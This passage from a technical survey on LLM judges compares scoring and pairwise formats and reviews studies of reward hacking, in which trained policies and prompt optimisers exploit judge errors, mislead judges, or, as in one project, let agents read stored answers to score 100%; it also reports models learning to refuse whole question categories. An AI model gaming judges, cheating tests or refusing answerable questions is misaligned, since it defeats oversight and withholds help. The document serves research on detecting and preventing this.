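The overall correlation is 0.97 because the judge correctly gives lower scores to the answers to the hard prompt. But it chooses the worse answer for both prompts. Subtracting each prompt's average from its scores leaves only the differences between answers to the same prompt, and on these the judge's correlation with the reference scores is −1. In Landesberg's data, this within-prompt correlation was 0.27. Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variation in the reference scores and 74% in GPT-5's.

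Ties made the choice harder. GPT-5 gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. In a sample of 500 prompts, at least two answers shared the top score 99% of the time, so the choice was usually a random draw among the leaders. GPT-5's scores must have been bunched together, because only about 5% of pairs would have tied if it had used its roughly 20 values evenly and independently. The small number of values mattered less. Landesberg calculated that rounding a continuous score to 20 levels would lower recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%.

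Direct comparison recovered much of the lost information. On 7,000 pairs, GPT-5's recovery was 21.1% when it scored the answers separately and 61.2% when it compared them. In 3,662 of these pairs, the separate scores were tied although one answer had a higher reference score. When GPT-5 compared the answers in these tied pairs directly, it picked a winner in 97.9% of them, with an accuracy of 78.5%. It could therefore tell many of these answers apart even though it had scored them equally. The 61.2% is inflated, though, because choosing between two answers is easier than choosing among four, and 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer.

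The advantage disappeared in a stricter test in which the judges compared all six pairs of four answers.

| Judge | Prompts | Recovery from scores | Recovery from comparisons | Tokens used by comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 2.4 times as many |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 2.1 times as many |

These samples are small, and Landesberg gives no confidence intervals. GPT-5's recovery from scores was also far higher than the 21% in the main study, so the two tests must differ in some other way. The results show that a good result with two answers may not hold with four, but not that comparison is generally worse.

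The choice of judge can matter as much as the format. When five judges scored answers to the same 500 prompts, the share of the possible improvement they recovered ranged from 18.6% for Llama 3.3 70B, which had a within-prompt correlation of 0.23, to 69.4% for GPT-5.2, which had one of 0.70. Landesberg estimates that a judge needs a within-prompt correlation of about 0.42 to recover half of the possible improvement. A team can measure its judge's correlation by having people score several answers to each of its own prompts.

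### Choosing a prompt by pairwise verdicts

*LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses pairwise verdicts to choose the best wording for a prompt when no correct answers are available. The method runs two candidate prompts on the same input and has a judge pick the better output. It aims to find the Condorcet winner, the prompt that beats every other prompt more than half the time. If a cycle leaves no such prompt, it chooses the Copeland winner, the prompt that beats the most others.

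Comparing every pair of 50 prompts once takes 1,225 verdicts, so the optimizer concentrates on useful pairs. For each pair, it keeps a range of plausible win rates based on the verdicts so far. It draws a random win rate from each range and selects the prompt that beats the most others in the draw. The opponent is the prompt that does best against this first prompt in a second draw, excluding any that the first prompt has already clearly beaten. At regular intervals, a model also writes new variants of the leading prompt.

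After ten rounds of 50 verdicts each, the chosen prompt for one type of question scored 4.57 out of 5, compared with 4.45 when the pairs were chosen at random. Among methods that don't use correct answers, the optimizer had the highest accuracy on 13 of 16 multiple-choice reasoning tasks. Choosing by comparison beat choosing by average score in seven of eight tests on open-ended questions.

The result depends on whether the judge can recognise a correct answer. On a geometric shapes task, Llama 3.3 70B picked the correct answer from two different ones only 59% of the time, and the prompt it selected was 11.4 points less accurate than one selected using the correct answers. Claude 4.5 Sonnet picked the correct answer 87% of the time and led to a better prompt. Wu and colleagues suggest using an expensive judge to choose the prompt, then running that prompt on a cheaper model.

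Ten graduate students also compared 20 pairs of outputs, each with one from the paper's method and one from a competing method, without knowing which was which. On average, 87% of the students preferred the output that Llama had scored higher.

The check involved 200 votes but only 20 pairs. Because the ten votes on each pair all test the same judgment by Llama, the margin of error could be as large as 16 percentage points, compared with about 5 if every vote were independent. The check can show that Llama's scores agree with people more often than chance, but it can't reliably distinguish a judge with 75% agreement from one with 95%. With only five pairs for each of the four question types, it also can't show whether Llama is worse on one type.

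The check also can't detect differences that Llama missed, because Llama gave the two outputs different scores in all 20 pairs. It tested Llama as a judge that scores outputs against a correct answer, not as the pairwise judge that selected the prompts. To validate the optimizer's verdicts, people would have to judge a random sample of the pairs it compared, including the close ones.

### When pairwise rewards are worth the cost

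Comparison has an advantage over scoring partly because most teams use the judge's most likely score, which can produce ties. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) instead averaged all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each. If a judge gives a 60% probability to 7 and 40% to 8, the score is 7.4 rather than 7. Averaging makes ties rare and needs no extra calls, but the judge has to expose its probabilities.

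On RewardBench, averaging raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% when it scored responses separately, still below the 90.5% of its best pairwise method. For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, averaging raised accuracy from 72.2% to 79.3%, above its best pairwise result of 76.8%. A small judge may therefore gain nothing from the extra computation that pairwise comparison requires.

Training can also narrow the gap between the two formats. For *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train pairwise and pointwise judges on the same 22,000 pairs of answers. The pairwise judge was rewarded for picking the better answer. The pointwise judge scored each answer separately and was rewarded when the better one got the higher score, so its training needed no human scores.

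Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that the pointwise judges do better than the pairwise judges when a pairwise judge has to be right in both orders. This measure gives a pairwise judge no credit if its verdict changes with the order, although it was right in one of the two. The table adds a more even comparison, which averages a pairwise judge's score over the two orders and gives a pointwise judge half a point for each tie.

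| Benchmark and model size | Pairwise, right in both orders | Pairwise, average of both orders | Pointwise, ties as wrong | Pointwise, ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness, 8 billion parameters | 39.1% | 58.8% | 53.8% | 58.5% |
| PPE Correctness, 70 billion | 61.2% | 72.6% | 65.0% | 71.9% |
| JudgeBench, 8 billion | 42.0% | 57.3% | 57.7% | 61.7% |
| JudgeBench, 70 billion | 60.0% | 70.8% | 60.0% | 68.3% |

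On this measure, the two formats are almost equal on PPE Correctness, a set of 12,700 pairs with checkable answers. The differences on JudgeBench go in opposite directions and could be due to chance, since JudgeBench has only 350 pairs. The pointwise judge isn't clearly more accurate, but it needs only eight calls for eight answers, while the pairwise judge needs 28 or 56.

The questions in these benchmarks mostly have correct answers, and pairwise judges may be more useful for questions of taste. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) improved a pairwise judge on such questions by also training it on annotators' written reasons. A copy of the judge saw the reason for each preference, and the judge learned to imitate that copy without seeing the reason. This raised accuracy on subjective categories by 2 to 9 percentage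 points compared with training on verdicts alone. The study didn't include a pointwise judge, so it doesn't show that pairwise comparison is necessary, but it suggests that collecting reasons can be a better use of money than collecting more verdicts.

Pairwise rewards take less compute when the judge compares each answer with a reference. In *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, models trained this way scored about 4 points higher on average than models trained on scores the same judge gave to each answer separately. But scoring with written criteria for each prompt did just as well. The reference may also have helped by showing the judge a good answer, which doesn't require a pairwise verdict.

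Comparing all pairs is therefore hard to justify for most training. With 10,000 prompts and eight answers to each, judging every pair in both orders takes 560,000 calls, compared with 80,000 for scoring each answer separately. It also makes the reward more sensitive to tone and style. A trained pointwise judge or a comparison with a reference is a better starting point, and more comparisons are justified only if a test on the team's own answers shows a clear gain in within-prompt accuracy.

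Comparing pairs adds few calls when a team is choosing one answer from a small set, and a strong judge may separate answers that its scores leave tied. The team can score all eight answers, then compare only those tied for the top score. If three are tied, this takes 14 calls (8 to score the answers and 6 to compare the three pairs in both orders), instead of 56 to compare every pair in both orders. Landesberg's results on tied pairs suggest this could work well, but the stricter test with four answers is a reason to check it against human choices first.

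## What happens to verdicts when a model is trained against the judge

A judge's agreement rate is measured on a particular set of answers that people also judged, but training against the judge changes the answers a model produces. Answers that the judge favors become more likely, including those it favors by mistake. An error that barely affects the agreement rate on a test set can therefore become common during training.

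Suppose a judge is right about 95% of a policy's answers, and one answer in 200 has a flaw that the judge always accepts. This flaw lowers the judge's agreement with humans by half a percentage point. If training leads the policy to put the flaw in nearly every answer, the judge will be wrong about nearly all of them, although the judge hasn't changed.

### Which errors a policy finds

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which of a judge's errors a policy would exploit first. A flaw in an answer earns a reward only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it, so they multiplied the two rates. With 256 answers per training step, a flaw that appears in 4% of answers and passes 60% of the time earns about six rewards per step, while one that appears in 0.3% of answers and passes 90% of the time earns fewer than one. In all 12 main runs with exploitation,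 the policy first exploited the flaw with the highest product. Choosing the flaw with the highest acceptance rate would have given the correct prediction in only six of those runs.

Higher accuracy on ordinary answers didn't make a judge harder to exploit. One judge was 97.9% accurate on ordinary answers, but policies exploited it in all three runs on hard prompts. The model it was built from was 93.3% accurate, but it accepted the flaws less often, and a policy exploited it in one run out of three.

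Exploitation happened only on hard prompts, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. The way GRPO calculates advantages may explain this. If the judge accepts one answer in a group of eight, that answer's advantage is 2.65, but if it accepts six, each gets 0.58. On a hard prompt, a flawed answer that the judge accepts is often the only accepted answer, so training reinforces it strongly.

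The flaws were rare in the original model (19 of 174,760 answers), so the researchers added examples of them to its earlier training. Without those examples, the policy exploited no flaws within 300 steps. So although the method is good at predicting which flaw comes first, the experiment can't show how often exploitation occurs in ordinary training.

### The true score rises, then falls

The classic measurement comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. It labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of those labels. They then trained a policy to raise a small model's score and tracked the scores from both models. The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's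 score rose at first and then fell.

For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the large model's score:

R(d) = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained policy and the original one, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls back to its starting level at d = e^(α/β). A policy therefore loses everything it gained once d reaches about 2.7 times its value at the peak.

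Larger reward models gave higher peaks. More labels also helped, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues didn't find an explicit law for dataset size. Policy size mattered little, since policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance.

These reward models learned from pairwise comparisons but scored one answer at a time. Training a policy directly on preference pairs, as in DPO, has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula also fitted policies trained this way, using GPT-4's win rates in place of the true score. Correcting for length during training didn't prevent the decline in win rates and may have made it worse.

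### How far acceptance can exceed accuracy

When answers are either right or wrong, the judge's error rates determine how much it overstates a policy's accuracy. Let a be the share of answers that are correct, f the false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers the judge accepts) and m the false-negative rate (the share of correct answers it rejects). The earlier equation for a reported win rate then becomes:

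share accepted = a × (1 − m) + (1 − a) × f

Subtracting the true accuracy a gives the gap:

gap = (1 − a) × f − a × m

Since f can't exceed 1, the gap can't exceed 1 − a. A policy that is right 90% of the time can look at most 10 points better than it is, while one that is right 20% of the time can look up to 80 points better.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) came close to that limit. A small model, Qwen3-4B, answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without a reference answer, and was trained with DPO to prefer the ones it had accepted. A program checked the final answers against the correct ones, but the training didn't use its results.

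| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| Answers the judge accepted | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Gap | 50.7 points | 73.6 points |
| Largest possible gap | 79.1 points | 79.8 points |
| Correct answers rejected | 3.6% | about 3.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 65.1% | about 93% |

After training, about 94 of every 100 answers passed, and about 74 of those were wrong. The final 93% comes from applying the formula to the averages over three runs. Zhou gives error rates for only one run, in which the judge accepted 90.6% of the wrong answers. With that rate, the formula gives an acceptance rate of 91.8%, slightly below the three-run average.

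Training against the judge caused the increase in the judge's overstatement. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the overstatement stayed about the same and accuracy rose by 3 points.

But this judge was poor from the start. It accepted nearly two thirds of the wrong answers, so it was right about only 48% of all answers, and a small set of labelled answers would have revealed this. Zhou also deliberately lowered the policy's accuracy by making it answer without reasoning. When the policy could reason, on a related set of problems, it started at 84% accuracy, and the gap after training was 8.6 points out of a possible 16.

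### Judges that reason before scoring

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges that reason before scoring are harder to exploit on open-ended requests. Its judges were small Qwen3 models trained to imitate the scores, from 0 to 9, that a stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, gave to single answers. Some scored answers immediately and others reasoned first. Each judge then supplied the reward for training policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and gpt-oss-120b graded the trained policies' answers.

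| Small judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b (alpha) | How gpt-oss-120b scored the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Fell after an early peak |
| 14B, no reasoning, with written criteria for each request | 0.897 | Fell after an early peak |
| 8B, reasoning, not shown gpt-oss-120b's reasoning in training | 0.860 | Fell after an early peak |
| 8B, trained on medium-length reasoning | 0.860 | Better, but below the two judges below |
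| 4B, trained on long reasoning | 0.859 | Kept rising to a high level |
| 8B, trained on long reasoning | 0.893 | Kept rising to a high level |

Agreement on ordinary answers didn't predict how training would turn out: three judges had an alpha of about 0.86, yet the policies trained on them ended up very different. Larger judges without reasoning delayed the fall but didn't prevent it.

The high scores in the last two rows came from outputs that misled the judges, including gpt-oss-120b. One of these policies, based on Llama-3.1-8B, also scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5, on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard V2, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash. Neither a judge from another developer nor a switch to pairwise comparison exposed the problem.

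### Judge quality or the capability gap

A policy might exploit a judge because the judge is weak in absolute terms, or because it is weak relative to the policy. The difference matters to a team that keeps one judge while its policy improves. Wang (2026) tested both explanations in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, using 12 pairings of policy and judge. The policies had 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters and solved school mathematics problems. The judges saw one solution at a time, without a reference, and classified its final answer as correct or incorrect.

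Wang measured judge quality by AUC, the probability that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. The table covers five judges, each paired with the smaller policy.

| Judge | AUC before training | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% |
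| OLMo 2 7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 99% |

Judges with higher AUC tended to be exploited less deeply. The rank correlation between AUC and depth of exploitation was −0.69 (interval −0.94 to −0.14) over all 12 pairings. Size alone was a poor predictor of how deeply a judge was exploited, as the differences between the 7B and 8B judges show.

One planned comparison contradicts the idea that the gap between judge and policy determines how quickly the judge fails. The 3B judge had a larger lead over the 0.5B policy than the 7B judge had over the 1.5B policy, so it should have lasted at least as long. Instead, it was halfway to accepting every wrong answer after about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the 7B judge. But the depth of exploitation also correlated with the gap (−0.30), and 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations formally.

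The policies' accuracy didn't detectably improve under any judge. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly as a control, the 1.5B policy gained 5.4 points (interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judges caused its lack of progress. The 0.5B policy showed no clear gain even in the control run, so its flat accuracy may not be due to the judges.

All the judges gave one-word verdicts without reasoning, and only one was smaller than its policy. That judge solved about as many problems as the policy did, so the experiment barely tests a weak judge supervising a stronger model.

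Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, did test this at Google DeepMind. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The policy's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the reward kept rising. When they weakened the judge further by switching off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, the policy exploited it sooner. This fits both explanations, because weakening the judge lowers its quality and widens the gap.

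### Twelve verdicts that decided a whole category

False negatives are dangerous too. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), Yue and Vance found that a few wrongly rejected answers can teach a model to stop answering a whole category of questions. They trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. The judges assessed one answer at a time and accepted it if they estimated that its probability of being correct was above a threshold.

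Of the 750 training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a former state, such as the Roman Empire or Yugoslavia. Llama-3.1-8B answered 12 of these correctly, but one strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 answers. On questions it hadn't trained on, the model refused after training to name 98% of the former-state capitals it could name before. It still named nearly all the capitals of present-day states. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the model gave the right capital for 94% of the former states it had refused to answer about, so training hadn't erased most of those answers.

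The judge rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave the answer a probability of 0.96 and its threshold was about 0.98. Rejections like this led the trained model to refuse whole categories of questions, because refusing brought more reward. If a judge accepts 40% of the answers in a category, answering scores 0.4 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0.5.

To check the cause, Yue and Vance copied a more lenient judge's verdicts and changed only those on the 12 answers. The model refused to answer 5% of questions about unseen former-state capitals when all 12 answers were accepted, and 90% when all 12 were rejected. Its overall abstention rate didn't reveal the problem, because it said "I don't know" to only 6% to 8% of all questions. Measuring the judge's agreement with correct labels wouldn't have helped much either, since 11 wrong verdicts in 750 lower agreement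 by only 1.5 points.

The paper recommends checking the judge before training on answers that the model gives consistently, and counting the judge's rejections by kind of question. After training, a team should count the model's refusals in the same way. The experiments covered only short factual answers, so it is unknown whether a judge's tendency to reject certain answers also carries over to the model in longer writing. A comparable check for a chat model would look for topics or styles of request on which the judge is unusually harsh.

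### Optimising a prompt instead of a model

Rewriting a model's prompt can also exploit a judge, without any change to the model's weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which one language model (the optimiser) repeatedly rewrote the prompt of another (an agent that reviewed contracts). A judge checked whether the agent's explanations matched those of human reviewers. The optimiser identified legal terms the judge favoured and rewrote the prompt to tell the agent to use them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at identifying defects in the contracts.

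The same project tuned a judge's prompt for scoring software quality. The judge matched the reference scores exactly on 80% of the 15 cases used for tuning, but on only 51.9% of all 54 cases. If it still matched 12 of those 15, it matched 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

Overfitting probably explains part of this fall, but 15 cases is a very small sample, and the 95% interval around 12 out of 15 runs from about 54% to 93%. Senior engineers scored those 15 cases, while another model, tuned to their scores, labelled the other 39, so some of the extra disagreement may come from that model's errors.

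The software around a judge can also reward a bad change. In another case, the optimiser deleted the judge's scoring criteria, and the judge stopped returning readable scores. The software recorded each missing score as 3 out of 5, which happened to be closer to the human average, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system adopted the broken prompt. A pairwise system that records unreadable verdicts as ties has the same weakness, because a policy can turn losses into ties by producing answers that disrupt the judge's output.

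### What carries over to pairwise rewards

Most of this evidence comes from pointwise judges, which see one answer at a time. Lyu and colleagues, Zhou, Wang, and Yue and Vance all used them, as did Liu and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues in their main experiments. Only two of the experiments used a pairwise judge as the reward.

In the first, Liu and colleagues trained two 8B judges to imitate gpt-oss-120b's choices between two answers, then trained a policy against each. The judge without reasoning matched those choices 90.0% of the time and the one with reasoning 94.8%. Each answer's reward was its win rate against the other answers in its group. As with pointwise judges, the policy trained on the judge without reasoning got worse as judged by gpt-oss-120b, and the one trained on the reasoning judge earned high scores by misleading the judges.

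That second policy scored 86.2% on the hard prompts in Arena-Hard V2, compared with 39.1% for the earlier pointwise-trained policy. Pairwise training may have better prepared the policy to mislead a pairwise judge, but its training judge was also larger (8B instead of 4B), so the cause of the difference is unclear. Training with the pairwise judge took about six times as long as with a pointwise judge, and the researchers didn't run larger experiments.

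In the other experiment, which compared the two formats more directly, Kenton and colleagues showed their judge two solutions to the same problem instead of one. The policy exploited this pairwise reward faster than the pointwise reward, because the judge based some of its preferences on things other than correctness. This was a preliminary experiment on mathematics, but the result fits the earlier finding that comparison makes judges more sensitive to tone and style.

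The formula for the gap also applies when the reward is a win rate against a fixed reference answer. If W is the share of comparisons that the policy wins according to humans, the reported win rate can exceed W by at most 1 − W. For a policy that wins half the time according to humans, the reported win rate could be up to 50 percentage points too high.

Win rates within a group always average one half, so a team can't detect exploitation from the reward curve. It needs a separate comparison with a fixed baseline, such as the GPT-4o answers that Liu and colleagues used.

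Groups of nearly equal answers are another risk. If a pointwise judge gives them all the same score, they have no effect on the policy, but a pairwise judge that never returns a tie may still rank eight such answers from best to worst, giving them advantages from about +1.5 to −1.5. If the answers differ only in style, training then reinforces stylistic differences as strongly as it would real differences in quality. Allowing ties, and recording one whenever swapping the order of the answers changes the verdict, should reduce this effect.

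### Stronger judges, criteria and references

A stronger judge usually delays exploitation, but none of these experiments shows that a stronger judge prevents it. After Zhou trained the 4B model on its own verdicts, a 14B judge from the same family accepted 77% of the wrong answers, up from 57% before training. The 14B judge had never supplied a reward, so the policy had learned to exploit errors that both judges make.

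Written criteria didn't protect Liu and colleagues' 14B judge either. In Wahi's project, four rounds of rewriting the judge's criteria brought no improvement, but asking the judge for its reasons before its score raised exact agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%, or five more cases out of 54.

Even giving the judge a human reference answer isn't enough to keep its scores reliable when a model is trained on them. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) trained a small model to predict what a person would say next in a conversation. The judge saw the real reply and scored how well the model's prediction matched its meaning and how completely it covered the information. These criteria seem hard to satisfy without predicting the reply well, and the scores rose throughout training.

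The model nevertheless became worse at the task. The average log-probability it gave to the real replies fell from −3.56 to −4.4, or to −10.2 when the model could reason first. Ordinary training on the human replies raised it to −1.72. In a blind comparison of 100 samples, the two annotators preferred the original model's reply to the real one 36.5% of the time, but never preferred a judge-trained model's reply. The judge-trained models had become wordy and too eager to please. Giving the judge a reference and a sensible definition of "same meaning" didn't make it safe to train against, though it was only a 3B model and a stronger one might have done better.

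### Panels and critics

Averaging several judges removes the errors they don't share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse how much is left. If J judges have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the panel's error is:

σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

If five judges each have variance σ² and their pairwise correlation is 0.5, the variance of their average is 0.6 σ², and adding more judges at that correlation can't bring it below 0.5 σ². The five judges are equivalent to only about 1.7 independent ones. In one of the paper's tests with real models, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

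Disagreement within the panel can't reveal a shared error, because an extra point from every judge leaves the differences between their scores unchanged.

When Afrin and Shihab used panels of LLM judges to choose among 32 answers to mathematics problems, five judges picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than one judge. No way of weighting the judges clearly beat a plain average. The model writing the answers solved only 3% of the problems, and the paper's one training experiment was too small to show whether panels help during training.

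Zhou's experiment trained a policy with a reward that required acceptance by three judges from different model families. The share of the policy's wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% before training to 73% after. The share accepted by a fourth judge, which had no part in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%. The policy had learned errors common to all four judges. A majority vote of five judges also failed to prevent errors on the former-state capitals, because most of the judges doubted the same answers.

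Debate gives the judge an opposing view instead of more votes. Kenton and colleagues trained their policy both to solve problems and to criticise solutions, rewarding the critic when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward was based on correct answers. It then stayed near its peak instead of falling, which matters more than the two-point gain. However, training was slower, and critiques had to be kept short. Without a length limit, they grew longer until the critic won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Training was stable with a limit of 150 words or less, although short critiques may leave out an explanation the judge needs.

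### Answering before judging

The most effective remedy in Zhou's experiments was to make the judge write its own final answer before it assessed the policy's. The judge then accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when it was only told to recalculate the solution. The judge could see the policy's answer in both cases, so without writing its own answer first, it was apparently adopting the policy's instead of checking it.

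A judge that solves each problem independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate, which was 7% on these problems. Zhou used this kind of verdict as the reward and hid the policy's answer until the judge had finished. After training, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

Having the judge commit to its own solution first works only if it can solve the task. On programming problems, this helped an 8B judge but made a 1.7B judge slightly easier to mislead, because most of the smaller judge's solutions were wrong. The method also requires answers that a program can match exactly. A travel plan has no single final answer, so a judge can't reject one just for differing from its own. The closest equivalent for such tasks is to have the judge list what a good answer must contain before it sees any candidates,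 as in the fact-list check for omissions. Zhou leaves this extension to future work.

Yue and Vance removed the judge. They sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained model and, if at least 20 agreed, treated the most common one as correct. If fewer agreed, only "I don't know" earned a reward. On average this worked as well as training on the correct answers, and the models refused to name only 9% to 11% of the former-state capitals they had known. One of the six combinations of model and dataset needed a stricter threshold, which a team can find only with some labelled questions. The method can also reward the model's consistent mistakes.

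### Hidden checks and early stopping

A team can catch exploitation by tracking a measure of quality that isn't part of the reward. For mathematics or code, a program can check answers to a held-out set of problems, as Zhou's did. The policy must not have access to the reference answers. In Wahi's project, agents with access to files found stored answers and scored 100% on 47 cases. Without that access, they passed 68.1%. Their success on one case revealed that they had used the stored answers, because its reference answer was faulty and no honest review could have produced it. Wahi now includes impossible cases so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

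For open-ended requests, the hidden check has to be human verdicts on new answers from the policy at several stages of training. A second LLM judge is cheaper but can miss the same errors as the first, as GPT-4.1 did when judging Liu and colleagues' policies.

Early stopping ends training before the true score falls. It fits the curve that Gao and colleagues found, in which the true score peaks and then falls, but the reward keeps rising after the peak, so only the true score shows when to stop. Kenton and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer a method whose true score stays at its peak. A penalty for moving away from the original policy doesn't solve the problem either. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it had the same effect on the true score as stopping earlier, and in Liu and colleagues' it didn't prevent exploitation.

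A team can have people compare the policy with its starting version at, say, five points in training and keep the version they prefer most often. With 200 decided pairs at each point, the win rate has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so only a large decline will be obvious. Using three annotators per pair would require 3,000 labels in total. Picking the best of five noisy results also tends to overstate the winner's quality, so the chosen version needs a final comparison on pairs not used to choose it.

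## Training a prompt compressor with a judge in the reward

A team can train a prompt compressor with reinforcement learning. The compressor writes a shorter version of a prompt, a second model answers it, and the reward depends on the quality of the answer and the number of tokens saved. The goal is to remove only what doesn't affect the answer. But quality is harder to measure than token savings, and a weak quality term lets the compressor raise its reward by deleting things the user needs.

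### How published compressors measure quality

Most published rewards don't use a judge. *Discrete Prompt Compression with Reinforcement Learning* (Jung and Kim, 2023) used ROUGE-L, which measures how far the answers to the full and shortened prompts share the same words in the same order. *Prompt Minimization* (Juston, Karim and colleagues, 2026) compared the two answers by BERTScore, which matches words by their embeddings. When a question has a known answer, the reward can check for it, as in *EFFCOMP* (Tungsununtham, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2026). *Cmprsr* (Zakazov, Sharipov and colleagues, 2025) tested how well the shortened text predicts a summary of the original.

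In the table, r is the compression ratio and s = 1 − r is the share of tokens saved.

| Quality term | Reward |
|---|---|
| Word overlap between the two answers | s if the overlap reaches a threshold, −λ if it doesn't |
| Embedding similarity between the two answers | 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × s |
| Correct answer | α + (1 − α) × s if correct, −(1 − α) × s if wrong |
| Predicting the original's summary | 1 / (1 − L) + 1 − max(0, r − target ratio) |

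Here λ is a fixed penalty, α is the weight on correctness, and L is the average log-probability of the summary's tokens when the model sees only the shortened text.

A threshold stops a short prompt that ruins the answer from earning a reward by saving more tokens. Word overlap is a crude test, though, because it penalises a good paraphrase and barely changes when a "not" is missing. Jung and Kim's compressor removed about 25% of the tokens. They used ChatGPT to compare answers only in the evaluation, where 50% meant parity with the original prompts. The short prompts scored between 41.9% and 49.1%, depending on the model and test set.

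Embedding similarity barely penalized the compressor for dropping content. Juston and colleagues tested three compression methods on 60 prompts averaging 128 words. Two searched for short prompts without training a model, and the third trained a compressor by reinforcement learning. With Llama 3.1 8B, one search method cut prompts to 4% of their length, or about five words for an average prompt, and the answers still scored 0.89 on BERTScore, a measure of embedding similarity. The trained compressor kept 22% and also scored 0.89. Across all methods and both models tested, BERTScore stayed between 0.88 and 0.90. If the reward weights BERTScore and compression equally, moving from the bottom to the top of that range adds only 0.01, while cutting a prompt from 25% to 4% of its length adds about 0.1.

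Five words are unlikely to carry the content of a 128-word request, so the similarity score probably missed a lot. There is some doubt about what the length ratio measured, because the paper's text defines it on prompts but its formula uses the symbols for answers. Juston and colleagues acknowledge that similarity scores can miss nuances and suggest adding a preference model or factual checks.

Correctness is a better reward signal than a judge's verdict when answers can be checked. In Tungsununtham and colleagues' reward, with α at 0.8, a correct answer earns 0.98 if the compressor removed 90% of the text and 0.90 if it removed half. For the same two amounts of compression, a wrong answer earns −0.18 and −0.10. If some attempts on a question succeed, training favours the shortest successful one. If all fail, it favours the one that kept the most text, whereas a fixed penalty would treat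 all the failures alike.

They also removed training questions that the answering model gets wrong even with all the text, because the compressor learns from these to keep everything, and questions that the model gets right with no text, because the compressor learns from these to delete everything.

On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, the compressor kept about 2.5% of the text. The answering model got 36.3% of the questions right with the compressed text, compared with 34.6% with the full documents. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a similar dataset that the compressor wasn't trained on, keeping about 5% of the text lowered accuracy from 29.1% to 25.0%.

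The reward also helped the compressor keep facts that support an answer without stating it. A version trained only to find sentences containing the answer kept 76% of the supporting sentences in HotpotQA. Adding the second training phase, with the reward, raised this to 91%. But this compressor is given the question and needs known answers for training, so the method doesn't transfer directly to open-ended requests.

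### A compressor that listed answers

Zakazov and colleagues also started with a reward based on questions. Their compressor, built on Qwen3-4B, shortened meeting transcripts without seeing the questions. A second model then answered questions from the shortened text, and the reward depended on whether its answers matched those from the full transcript.

The compressor learned to output many possible answers instead of compressing the transcript. The paper gives no examples or figures for this, but it could work because questions about a meeting often ask for a name, a date or an amount. One transcript in the paper's appendix reports 15% growth in overall sales and 23% in the enterprise division. A list such as "15%, 23%, Sarah, November" would contain the answers to several likely questions, but not what each item refers to. The answering model can often pick the item that fits, so the reward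 stays high even though the text is of little use for anything else.

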